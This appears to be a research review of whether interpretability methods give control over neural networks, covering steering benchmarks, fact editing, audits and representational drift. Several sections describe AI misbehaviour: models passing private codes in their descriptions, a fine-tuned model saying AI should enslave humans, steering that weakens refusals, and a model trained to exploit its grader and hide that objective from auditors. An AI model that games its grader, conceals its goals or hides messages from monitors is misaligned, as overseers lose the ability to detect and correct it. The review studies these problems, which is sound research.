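In small artificial networks, Dingeto found that the model writing the descriptions and the model reconstructing from them could use false words as a private code. One network had read a story in which Mia carries a compass through a forest, but the description put her at a market with a mirror. Replacing "mirror" with another word made the reconstruction worse, even though the story had no mirror. Most of this dependence disappeared when Dingeto used a reconstructing model that had been trained separately. Such codes appeared in all five of his standard runs.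 He found the same pattern in the language model Pythia-160M, where the reconstruction depended on 48% of the words that the descriptions reported from the text, although only 6% of the reported words were in it. In the Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little evidence of hidden messages, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely worsened the reconstruction.

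Dingeto's remedy, like OpenAI's, is to change the network that people want to read. He gave it an extra training task that keeps chosen facts readable by a simple probe. In the artificial networks, new descriptions of these facts were then almost always true. In Pythia-160M, the share of reported words that were in the text rose from about 6% to between 44% and 46%, although the private codes didn't disappear. Probes on the activations were more reliable than the descriptions. The benefit was limited to the chosen facts, so a developer would have to know which facts to protect before training the model.

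### Whether to aim for a complete explanation

Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It would instead work on specific safety problems, judge its methods by how well they performed on measurable tasks, and try simple techniques before complicated ones. The team had already cut back its work on sparse autoencoders that spring, after disappointing results on practical tasks.

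Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse weights, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that people were dismissing the ambitious programme too early, and pointed to researchers' progress in finding circuits that are simple and still faithful to the network.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as evidence of progress. A team that chooses its methods by their results on present models quickly learns what works on those models. It learns less about whether a method will still work on a model that is more capable or is trying to evade it. Knowing why a method works makes that easier to judge. But a complete explanation of a one-layer network has not led to one of a large network. DeepMind's change of aims is evidence that experienced researchers consider a complete explanation too far off to plan around, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

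The two camps also agree on much. On Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, Nanda joined Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Tom McGrath of Goodfire in comparing the study of AI models to biology, because in both fields the mechanisms arise without anyone designing them. Biologists have no complete account of a cell, but they can explain many of its processes and develop drugs that act on them. Anthropic's target for 2027, reliably detecting most problems in a model, doesn't require a complete account of the model either.

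### The kinds of understanding that exist now

| Systems | What researchers can explain | How much | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformers that add modulo 113 | The whole algorithm | About 95% of the variation in the scores | Deleting parts of the computation |
| One-layer transformers that pick the largest number | Why the network is right on most inputs | Enough to prove a minimum accuracy | Mathematical proof |
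| Sparse models with up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuits for a few simple coding tasks | Most of the behaviour on those tasks | Removing the circuit, or everything else |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Some of the steps behind single answers | About a quarter of the prompts tried | Changing features |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Hidden intermediate steps | Swaps work in 54% to 70% of trials | Swapping concepts |
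| Claude models up to Opus 4.6 | The general subject of an activation | 60% to 80% of the variance | Reconstruction and steering |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | The general subject of an activation | At least 2% of specific claims affect the score | Altering single claims |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the rows. Dingeto's audit shows that explaining 80% of the variance in an activation is much less than explaining 80% of what a model does.

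Premise 4, that nobody knows how a network encodes its concepts, fairly described large language models in 2020. It is now false as a general claim about networks, and partly false even for large models. Researchers can find the direction for "spider" in a commercial model and predict what will happen when they replace it with the one for "ant". This meets the definition of mechanistic understanding for that one step, although the prediction fails in about three trials out of ten.

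No one has a complete mechanistic account of a large language model, or of any broad ability such as writing in Spanish. None of these interpretability methods can establish that a model lacks a particular plan or capability, because each leaves a large part of the network unexplained, and the plan or capability could be there. People who want to use the methods for control therefore have to work with partial explanations, without knowing how much of the network they cover. Experiments can measure whether these explanations give better control than ignoring the model's internals.

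## Experiments that compare control with and without knowledge of the inside

Researchers can test whether knowledge of a network's internals improves control by giving the same task to methods that use this knowledge and methods that ignore it. In most comparisons so far, the methods that ignore the internals have done at least as well.

### Steering against plain instructions

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of getting a language model to bring a given concept into its answers. The experiments used two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and 500 concepts for each layer tested. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the user asks for a soup recipe, a good answer is a usable recipe that also mentions the bridge.

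Prompting and fine-tuning need no knowledge of the internals. In prompting, another language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. In fine-tuning, they train the finished model further on a small set of answers that contain the concept. The steering methods differ in how they find the vector to add. For instance, "difference in means" takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it.

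A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it addressed the request and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero for any grade makes the score zero. An answer that discusses the bridge but not the soup therefore scores zero. For each concept, the researchers used half of the requests to choose the best of 14 steering strengths and the other half to measure the score.

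They also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained both to detect and to produce the concept | 0.543 | 0.938 |
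| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting steered best, and its lead was larger on the larger model. The probe detected concepts almost as well as any method but was nearly useless for steering. When Wu and colleagues chose autoencoder features by how well those features detected the concept, the detection score rose to 0.917 but steering got slightly worse. Finding where a network holds information is evidently a different problem from changing how the network uses it.

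Among the steering methods, ReFT-r1 came closest to matching prompting. It changes the network's activations, but it learns the direction of the change from example answers, so its users don't have to understand the network beforehand. Its success is therefore weak evidence that understanding helps.

### Attempts to close the gap

Later work narrowed the difference. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that some autoencoder features respond to a concept in the input, others affect the output, and few do both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the steering score.

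Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". Steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. The comparison with LoRA favours their features, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts, which *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) describes as often very fine-grained. Jørgensen and Hansen found that prompting also did better with the simpler Stack Exchange topics than with AxBench's concepts. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products.

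In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) used knowledge of the internals more successfully. They recorded a model's activations with and without an instruction and found that the instruction changed them strongly at some words and hardly at all at others. Most steering methods push equally hard at every word. Heyman and Vandeputte instead trained a function to set the strength from the activations themselves:

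new activation = a + α · ReLU(w · a + b) · z

Here a is the old activation, z is the steering direction and α is the overall strength. Training finds w and b, which determine how strongly to steer at each word. This method beat earlier steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. The researchers improved control by studying how the network responds to an instruction, so mechanistic knowledge helped in this case.

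The advantage over prompting shrinks or disappears when side effects are taken into account. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, on the same two Gemma models. They measured the target concept as well as general knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, resistance to misuse and other abilities. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without doing more damage to other abilities. On the larger model, one version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept grade by 1.30 points, with an average loss of 0.12 on a normalised scale of side effects.

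Steering does have the practical advantage that users can adjust its strength continuously. Prompting is hard to beat partly because, as Jørgensen and Hansen mention, developers train these models to follow instructions. The comparison therefore shows how well instructions work on a model that follows them, but the main reason to want direct control of an advanced system is that it might not follow instructions. Prompting also isn't always better. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025), it had a clear advantage when models compared objects by kind but not when they compared them by size.

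### Whether steering changes only its target

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that AxBench doesn't measure whether steering one concept disturbs others. AxBench therefore can't test premise 3 of the 2020 argument, which is about partial control.

Researchers have since begun to measure the side effects of steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) gives a method for building a table of how steering each behaviour affects every other one. *STR* (2026) cites experiments in which steering made a model more vulnerable to prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Ordinary tests would not have detected this, because the model's general abilities and ordinary refusals were intact.

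Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a repair that looked perfect. They mainly tested a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, by asking it whether one statement follows from another. The model correctly accepted that if Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice. But it also accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. It rejected none of the 4,957 false inferences in the test.

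The researchers made a steering vector by subtracting the model's average activations when it failed from its average activations when it succeeded. When they applied the vector only to the kinds of question that the model got wrong, accuracy on those questions rose to 100%, and nothing else changed. In real use, however, nobody would know in advance which questions needed the vector. When the researchers also applied it to valid inferences, the model rejected about 300 out of 500, and accuracy on these fell from 99.6% to 40.4%.

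The vector changed the model's choice of label without repairing its logic. Almost all the successes were cases where the right answer was "entailment", and almost all the failures were cases where it was "contradiction", so the difference between them mostly captured the choice of label. Raising the score of the word "contradiction" directly had the same effect as steering. Applying the vector only when the model wrote its final label produced the full effect, while applying it only during the preceding reasoning produced none.

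Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength avoided the damage, but one of their tables lists perfect accuracy at weaker settings, so the result is well supported only at the strength they chose. It is still a reason to interpret successful steering cautiously, because a researcher can act directly on a network's activations, get the intended answers and be wrong about what the intervention did.

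### Editing a fact

Some researchers change the weights instead of the activations. ROME, a method introduced in 2022, edits single facts, for example so that a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its developers used causal tracing to decide which layer to edit. They scrambled the model's representation of "Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations in one place at a time. If restoring a layer brought the answer back, the fact seemed to be stored there.

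In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* For many facts, they compared what tracing found in each layer with how well an edit in that layer worked, and found almost no relation. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, but researchers could predict the best layer far better from its average success on other facts than from tracing the fact they wanted to change.

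The edits were direct control, since they changed only a particular set of weights. Hase and colleagues' result counts against the assumption that locating a fact in a model shows where to change it. One possible explanation is that the information passes through many layers before reaching the output, so an edit can overwrite it in a layer other than the one where the model first retrieved it.

### The cat recogniser, nearly

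In 2020, the year of meanderingmoose's post, David Bau and colleagues published *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network*, which describes an experiment similar to the post's test case of the cat recogniser.

Their network sorted photos into 365 kinds of scene. One of its layers had 512 units, each of which checked every part of a photo for one pattern. The researchers ranked the units by how much the network's recognition of ski resorts depended on them. Several of the highest-ranked units responded to things people have words for, such as snow and mountain tops. Switching off the top 20 units reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from about 81% to about 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy across all scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

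By 2020, people could remove one category from a recogniser by acting on known parts, with little damage to the rest. This is strong evidence against premise 3 for that kind of network. It doesn't fully match the cat example, because the network had learned to name ski resorts, whereas a network trained only to separate cats from everything else might have no separate representation of Siamese cats. Bau and colleagues also needed labelled photos of ski resorts to find the right units, and a programmer with such photos could have retrained the network instead, as meanderingmoose suggested.

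Removing a concept from a language model is harder to verify. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes tests of published methods that erase a concept by turning down the matching autoencoder features. At weaker settings, some of the concept remained in the activations. Turning the features down further removes more of the concept but increases the risk of damaging something else.

Switching off neurons can also correct a mistake that is hard to explain from outside. In 2024 the research organisation Transluce examined why Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Its tool listed the neurons that contributed most to the answer, including groups associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses, where 9:11 does come after 9:9. With these neurons switched off, the model gave the right answer, which supports the idea that these associations contributed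 to the error. But a single demonstration doesn't show whether this repair was better than a clearer prompt or a few training examples.

### Misbehaviour that nobody trained for

Training can change much more of a model's behavior than its designers intend. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The examples contained nothing else harmful. But when asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were of this kind, compared with none from the original model. They called this emergent misalignment.

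This is some of the best evidence for meanderingmoose's view that behaviours are connected. The researchers knew the full training recipe but could not predict the result from it. Behavioural experiments did show that the user's reason for requesting the code mattered. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the broad misbehaviour did not appear, although the code was the same.

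In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers then looked for the cause inside the model by comparing the activity of sparse autoencoder features before and after the fine-tuning. They found one feature that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned model reduced them. The many bad habits had apparently appeared together because they all depended on this feature. Looking inside gave a better explanation of the misalignment, but the researchers could also repair the model without knowing about the feature, by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples.

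In Anthropic's work on persona vectors, also from 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues used internal directions to prevent such changes. They started with a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They then collected answers with and without the trait, and used the difference between the average activations as the trait's direction. Steering against this direction after training reduced the trait but could also harm the model's general abilities. Steering *towards* the trait during training, and stopping afterwards, did less harm.

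Adding a sycophancy vector during training can make the trained model less sycophantic than it would otherwise be. Training changes the weights only as far as this reduces the loss, so if the vector already produces sycophantic answers, the weights don't have to change to produce them. When the researchers remove the vector, most of the sycophancy disappears. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea without using the model's internals. During training, the developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leaves it out when people use the model.

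### Changing what training rewards

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, compared internal and external methods of this kind in a realistic training process. The researchers, from Goodfire, studied preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Under the usual assumptions, the ideal result of this training is

p_new(answer) ∝ p_old(answer) × exp(reward / β)

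The two p's are the probabilities of an answer before and after training, and β determines how closely the model stays to its old behaviour. Suppose β is 1 and the raters' preferences add 0.7 to the reward of any answer with bold text. Even if nobody intends it, training then roughly doubles the probability of such an answer relative to that of an equally good answer without bold text, because exp(0.7) is about 2.

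In reward shaping, developers subtract a penalty for the unwanted property:

new reward = reward − λ × (score for the property)

The score comes from inside the model, for example from a probe or an autoencoder feature, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A penalty of 0.7 for bold text removes the unintended bonus.

Before training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public set of preference data, Bhalla and colleagues used autoencoder features to predict how the data would change the model. They looked for groups of features that were more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. Their predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in changes across the whole dataset (an R² of 0.9) and 58% of the variation in changes limited to certain kinds of prompt. The features also showed that some of the data rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests, and tests after training confirmed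 that the model had become less safe.

Developers usually discover such effects only after training. Predicting them from the data gives developers more control, even though training remains indirect. It also addresses part of the problem that emergent misalignment raises, although a method that compares preferred and rejected answers may miss effects that don't show in the answers.

The researchers then compared ways of preventing a model from learning unwanted traits. They first planted traits by altering 5% of the training examples. One of these, a habit of mentioning goblins, appeared in half of the model's answers on one set of tests. Inoculation prompting, steering during training and reward shaping all reduced the planted traits substantially. Knowledge of the model's internals therefore wasn't essential when the researchers already knew which trait they wanted to prevent.

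Internal information mattered more for the weakened safeguards. Bhalla and colleagues wanted models to refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, only reward shaping did this fairly consistently. Inoculation prompting brought no consistent benefit, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison. Among these experiments, this is the clearest case of internal information giving better control than an instruction. But a language model that grades answers by reading them could also supply a penalty score, so the result doesn't prove that the score has to come from inside the model being trained.

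When the researchers steered towards refusal on the preferred answers during training, the trained model unexpectedly became less responsive to the refusal vector. They suggest that the model had learned to bypass the intervention. Steering on the rejected answers instead worked better. Developers who train a network while intervening on its internals can therefore change the mechanism they rely on.

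### How far one behaviour can be separated from the rest

The same experiments measured how strongly behaviours are linked. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of formatting at a time, such as bold text, emojis or tables, but most methods reduced the other kinds too. A probe for bold text seemed to respond to a general decorated style, so penalising it made all the formatting plainer. Autoencoder features were more selective, perhaps because they split the style into narrower parts, but using them reduced the targeted formatting less.

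After training, the model showed four unwanted behaviours, each only with certain kinds of prompt: it flattered users who had speculative ideas about physics, wrote questionable fan fiction, recognised which benchmark a question came from, and invented web links on sensitive topics. The best available method reduced all four on average, but the effect was statistically reliable only for the invented links. The researchers think the other three are too closely tied to broader behaviours to be reduced separately. For example, to stop a model from flattering amateur physicists, developers may have to reduce its sycophancy in general. The data also contained few examples to work with.

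Ski resorts were almost completely separable, formatting styles were partly separable, and flattery about physics was hardly separable at all. These results fit neither premise 3 nor the hope that every behaviour can be controlled separately. What developers need to know for partial control depends on which behaviours share representations, which they have to find out case by case, but it is still much less than a complete account of the network.

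### Searching for a hidden objective

In the experiments described so far, people knew which behaviour they wanted to change. It is harder to find a problem without knowing what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers. For example, it had learned that the grader gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and it added chocolate even where it didn't belong. They also trained the model not to reveal this objective when asked.

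Four teams then investigated the model, knowing only that something might be wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective within 90 minutes. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

The three successful teams had access to both the network's internals and its training data, so internal access alone may not explain their success. Searching the training data helped them greatly, and it requires no understanding of how the network works. Sparse autoencoders also led auditors to relevant evidence. With only one team in the comparison group, the experiment can't separate these contributions or rule out differences in skill.

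*AuditBench*, a larger successor from 2026, compares tools more directly. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, which the models don't reveal when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that worked from outside by generating many varied prompts. The benefit of internal access also depends on the investigator, since some tools produced useful evidence on their own but didn't help the agent, which didn't always use that evidence well.

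Both experiments have the advantage that the researchers know the right answer, because they planted the behaviour themselves. An objective that arose by accident might be more diffuse and harder to recognise. The planted behaviours also had to show up in some of the model's responses, or nobody could have confirmed they existed, so an auditor who tries enough prompts can find them from outside.

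Amodei and Yudkowsky worry about a system that behaves well in every situation its developers can safely create. More prompts wouldn't help with such a system, so success on AuditBench is weak evidence about whether external methods would be enough. It also doesn't show that internal methods would work, since a more capable system might represent its plans in ways that present tools miss. A direct test would require a model that hides its objective under prompting as effectively as a real deceiver would, and an independent way to know that objective.

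## Why learned representations might keep changing

A probe, a steering vector or a dictionary of features describes a network as it was when researchers studied it. If the network keeps learning, the description may become inaccurate. According to premise 5, this is bound to happen in any system that can learn, but meanderingmoose gives no argument for this.

### What learning has to change

Learning requires some weights to change, but it can leave some representations unchanged. For example, developers often take a trained image network, freeze every layer except the last, and train that layer on photos of a new category, such as tapirs. The network learns to recognise tapirs, but its earlier layers respond to every photo exactly as before, so old probes on those layers still work.

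The shortcut is limited because the last layer can only recombine what the earlier layers represent. If they discard the difference between two breeds of cat, no setting of the last layer will recover it. A system that might have to learn anything at all would sooner or later have to change its earlier layers. Premise 5 is therefore more plausible for an open-ended learner than for a cat recogniser. A network whose weights stay fixed, such as the finished recogniser, isn't learning in this sense.

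### Re-encoding and change of content

Researchers can save two checkpoints of a network during training and run the same inputs through both, as they have done with language models. Let h(x) be the activations that input x produces at the earlier checkpoint, and h′(x) those at the later one. The change is a re-encoding if one function turns every h(x) into the matching h′(x) and another turns every h′(x) back into h(x), as with the swap of the two colour neurons in the toy layer.

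A representation's content has changed if the new activations can't be calculated from the old ones, or the old from the new. Suppose a network used to produce the same activations for Siamese and Burmese cats and now produces different ones. The new activations can't be calculated from the old, but the old can still be calculated from the new. The network has gained a distinction without losing any, so a suitable probe can still identify cats. Concepts become unreadable only when the network loses or redraws distinctions.

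Real activations are almost never exactly equal, so some very complicated function would nearly always fit. Researchers therefore test whether a simple function, usually a linear one, fits well enough.

The simplest re-encoding is a rotation. Take a network with two layers of weights and no ReLU or similar function between them:

y = W₂·W₁·x

The hidden activations are h = W₁·x. Now replace W₁ with R·W₁, where R is a rotation, and W₂ with W₂·R⁻¹, where R⁻¹ is the opposite rotation. The output is

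W₂·R⁻¹·R·W₁·x = W₂·W₁·x

Every output is the same as before, but the hidden activations are now R·h, so nobody could detect the change from the network's behaviour alone.

Suppose that blueness lies along a direction v of length 1 and size along a direction u at right angles to it. An object with blueness s and size t produces h = s·v + t·u. A probe for blueness takes the dot product with v, which gives s. After a rotation by θ in the plane of v and u, the same probe gives

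s·cos θ − t·sin θ

For an object with t = 0, the probe reads 87% of the signal after a rotation of 30 degrees, half after 60 degrees and nothing after 90 degrees. A new probe along the rotated direction would still read all of it. If t isn't zero, the old probe at 90 degrees measures size with the sign reversed, though its output is still labelled "blueness". Steering fails in the same way, because adding v after a rotation of 90 degrees gives the later layer a representation of a smaller object, not a bluer one.

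The repair takes little work, at least in this example. In a layer with n dimensions, researchers can work out R by comparing the old and new activations for n independent inputs. They can then use R to convert every old probe and steering vector, including those for concepts that didn't appear in the comparison. A map of the network's concepts would go out of date, as meanderingmoose feared, but researchers could update it without starting over.

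### Which changes leave a real network's outputs the same

Most networks apply a function such as ReLU to each neuron separately, which rules out arbitrary rotations of those neurons. Two kinds of change still leave the network's output exactly the same. One is swapping any two neurons in a layer along with their connections. The other is rescaling a ReLU neuron, for example by doubling its incoming weights and offset and halving its outgoing weights.

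Transformers have more freedom to change their representations. Their layers communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to, and no function acts on each number separately. In many current language models, the whole stream can therefore be rotated without changing the output, as long as the weights are adjusted to match. But the rotated versions may not all train the same way. Adam, a popular form of gradient descent, scales the step for each weight separately, so its path depends on the choice of coordinates.

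Large networks have more weights than the task requires, so they also have many equally good solutions that aren't rearrangements of one another. A network can therefore often change internally without performing worse, but some process still has to cause the change.

### How noise moves a network among good solutions

Gradient descent usually estimates the slope of the loss from a few examples at a time, and these estimates vary even when the network is as good as it will get. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, worked out the effect of this variation on the two-layer linear network. They trained the network to reproduce its input, using one example at a time and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With this penalty, only rotations and reflections leave the loss unchanged, whereas without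 it R could be any invertible matrix.

The best solutions form something like the floor of a valley. Each example knocks the network slightly off the floor, and the slope brings it back, but not to exactly the same place. Nothing corrects these small sideways shifts, so they add up to a random walk along the floor, which rotates the hidden representations. For inputs with n independent components of equal variance, the rate of the walk is

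D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / 16(1 − γ)

Here η is the learning rate and γ is the strength of the weight decay. After T steps, a representation has typically turned by about √(2DT) radians, while the angle is small. With η = 0.1, γ = 0.1 and n = 3, that is roughly 10 degrees after 200,000 steps. With η = 0.01 instead, the same rotation takes 200 million steps. Without weight decay there is no drift, because this network can then reproduce every input perfectly and no example moves its weights away from the minimum of the loss.

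Representations of inputs that appeared more often drifted more slowly. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov expect this to hold for nonlinear networks too, but they didn't test it. In a follow-up, *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025), representations of handwritten digits also approximately rotated during training. The drift came partly from aspects of the images that the task didn't require. It disappeared when the network had as many output dimensions as input dimensions, because no part of the input was then irrelevant to the task.

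Drift can also have a direction. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, illustrate this with two weights, a and b, and the loss (ab)². The loss is zero whenever b = 0, whatever the value of a. Suppose a = 2 and noise moves b to 0.1. The slope of the loss is 0.8 for b and 0.04 for a, so one step with a learning rate of 0.1 reduces b to 0.02 and a to 1.996. If noise moves b to −0.1 instead, a still falls. As this repeats, a shrinks towards values where noise in b raises the loss less.

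Ratzon and colleagues trained a network to predict what an animal would see next as it moved along a corridor. The network learned the task quickly. Over a much longer period, its performance stayed the same, but more and more of its neurons became inactive and the rest became more specific to particular places. After these changes levelled off, the neurons kept changing which places they responded to, with no overall trend. Nearly all of 1,151 simulations with different tasks and training methods showed fast learning followed by slow, directed change.

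When Ratzon and colleagues used plain gradient descent without noise, nothing changed after the network had learned the task. This is strong evidence against the claim that representations must keep changing in any system that can learn. But the researchers point out that a natural environment is never quite constant, so the slow phase might never end outside the laboratory. With the Adam optimizer, neurons also kept falling silent even without added noise.

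A network keeps performing well as its representations drift because its later layers adjust along with the earlier ones. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes a simulation in which performance fell sharply when the hidden weights drifted at random and the output weights stayed frozen. A researcher's fixed probe doesn't adjust to drift either, so it can also become less accurate.

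### Drift in the brains of mice

The term "representational drift" comes from neuroscience. In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) followed neurons in five mice for about a month. The mice had already learned to run a virtual T-shaped maze, turning left or right depending on whether the walls at the start were white or black. On a typical day, about 29% of active neurons carried information about the trial type. Only about 2% of those neurons did so on every day that the researchers could identify them.

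The population as a whole was more stable than its individual neurons. More than a week later, the researchers could still decode the trial type with the same readout, and few neurons switched their preference from one trial type to the other. This part of the cortex was also necessary for the task, since suppressing it in other mice reduced performance from about 85% correct to just above chance.

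The drift was more severe in the piriform cortex, which processes smells. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues recorded 379 neurons there in six mice over 32 days (*Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, 2020 preprint, published in Nature in 2021). Every eight days, each mouse smelled a set of four or eight odours. The pattern of activity for an odour turned by an average of 1.3 degrees a day. The accuracy of a classifier trained on the first moments of the responses fell from 74% on the first day to 33% on the last; guessing would give 25%. New classifiers could still tell the odours apart on any given day.

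In a related experiment, some mice learned to flee from an odour paired with an electric shock. They kept fleeing from it even though its representation drifted about as fast as those of neutral odours. Daily exposure to an odour slowed the drift of its representation to 0.4 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odours, but the drift sped up again when the exposure stopped. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov built their model partly to explain why representations of familiar odours drift less.

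A rotation can't explain everything that Schoonover and colleagues saw, because it would preserve the similarities between the representations of different odours. Those similarities changed too, and after a month their pattern was approaching chance. Knowing how the representations of some odours had changed would therefore not be enough to predict how the rest had. The similarities between representations may be better preserved in other parts of the cortex. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* cites earlier work in which drift within single regions was consistent with rotations and reflections.

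Some representations barely drift. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* found that responses in the olfactory bulb, which sends odor signals to the piriform cortex, stayed relatively stable over six months. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) cites experiments in which the visual cortex's responses to simple moving stripes were stable for weeks, while its responses to natural films changed considerably.

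Researchers disagree about the causes, and about how much of the change is in the neurons' code. An animal that looks at different parts of a film each week will have different neural responses even if its brain hasn't changed. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* suggests that this may be one reason natural films seem to produce more drift than stripes, but does not rule out genuine drift. In flying bats, differences in flight paths accounted for what had looked like drift in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation.

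Many of those who think the drift is genuine attribute it to continued learning, which alters the connections between neurons. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* shows in a model that fluctuations in how easily neurons fire can produce drift even when the connections stay the same. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025) suppressed certain cells that send signals into the hippocampus of mice. Drift there fell markedly, although the mice were moving through the same familiar virtual environments. So a particular circuit causes at least some drift, and engineers might be able to leave that circuit out of a learning system.

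These experiments support a weaker version of premise 5. A brain's representations can change almost completely while the behaviour that seems to depend on them stays the same. But the same brain also has representations that hardly change, so learning doesn't generally require constant change.

### When the concepts themselves change

Besides re-encoding its existing concepts, a system may also come to divide the world up differently. Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* describes how this could affect an agent's goal. An agent's ontology is the set of states or objects in its model of the world. If the agent's goal refers to states in one ontology and the agent adopts a better one, the goal may no longer refer to anything.

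De Blanc proposed translating the agent's goal from its old model into its new one. The agent tries to match the states of the two models so that its actions have effects that are as similar as possible in both. It then gives each new state the average value of the old states matched to it.

Suppose a heating agent's model has two states, "cold", worth 0, and "warm", worth 1. Its improved model divides "warm" into "comfortable" and "on fire", which are both worth 1 because both correspond to the old "warm". The agent has lost no concepts, and a probe could still detect "warm" perfectly, but the goal was adequate only while the agent couldn't tell the two states apart. A developer can therefore lose control even while identifying an old concept accurately, because the concept no longer makes the distinctions that matter.

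Unlike most trained networks, de Blanc's agents keep their goals and their models of the world in separate, explicit parts. But a developer who trains a model to avoid "harm" and then makes it far more knowledgeable faces a similar question about what the model's original concept of harm now covers.

Kaarel Hänni argues in *alignment is infinite* (2025) that such surprises will never end. He thinks there are endless new ways of thinking for an improving mind to adopt, and that no fixed protocol could deal with them all. People usually have to use a new way of thinking before they can understand it. Hänni doubts that anyone in 1900 could have prepared for the internet, or that humans could have prepared for language before they had it. He expects the understanding needed to manage growing intelligence to remain "forever mostly incomplete".

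Hänni's argument is about new concepts, so it doesn't imply that understanding existing ones becomes worthless. He compares the task to mathematics, where there is always more to discover but old theorems remain true and useful. He also accepts that making one particular system that is smarter than people and safe to create is a finite problem. He is mainly warning against expecting anyone, including an AI, to solve alignment once and for all.

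Steven Byrnes agrees that there may be endless concepts and thinking strategies to learn, but argues that a finite, understandable learning algorithm can find all of them. The human genome builds one such algorithm. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, became far better than any person even though nobody found the ideal settings for it.

Hänni and Byrnes can both be right, because understanding a learning algorithm is different from understanding what it will learn. Byrnes's point mostly supports the 2020 argument's first premise, that creating intelligence requires only the right starting conditions. It helps with control only if people can use the algorithm to influence which goals a system acquires without knowing in advance which concepts the system will use to pursue them.

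### Whether capable networks end up with the same concepts

If some concepts are much better than others for predicting the world, learning might eventually settle on them. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide range of learning systems will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. His reason is that most details of an object don't affect anything far away from it. For example, the pressure of a gas depends on a few summary quantities, such as its temperature, so anyone predicting the pressure can use these quantities and ignore the individual molecules.

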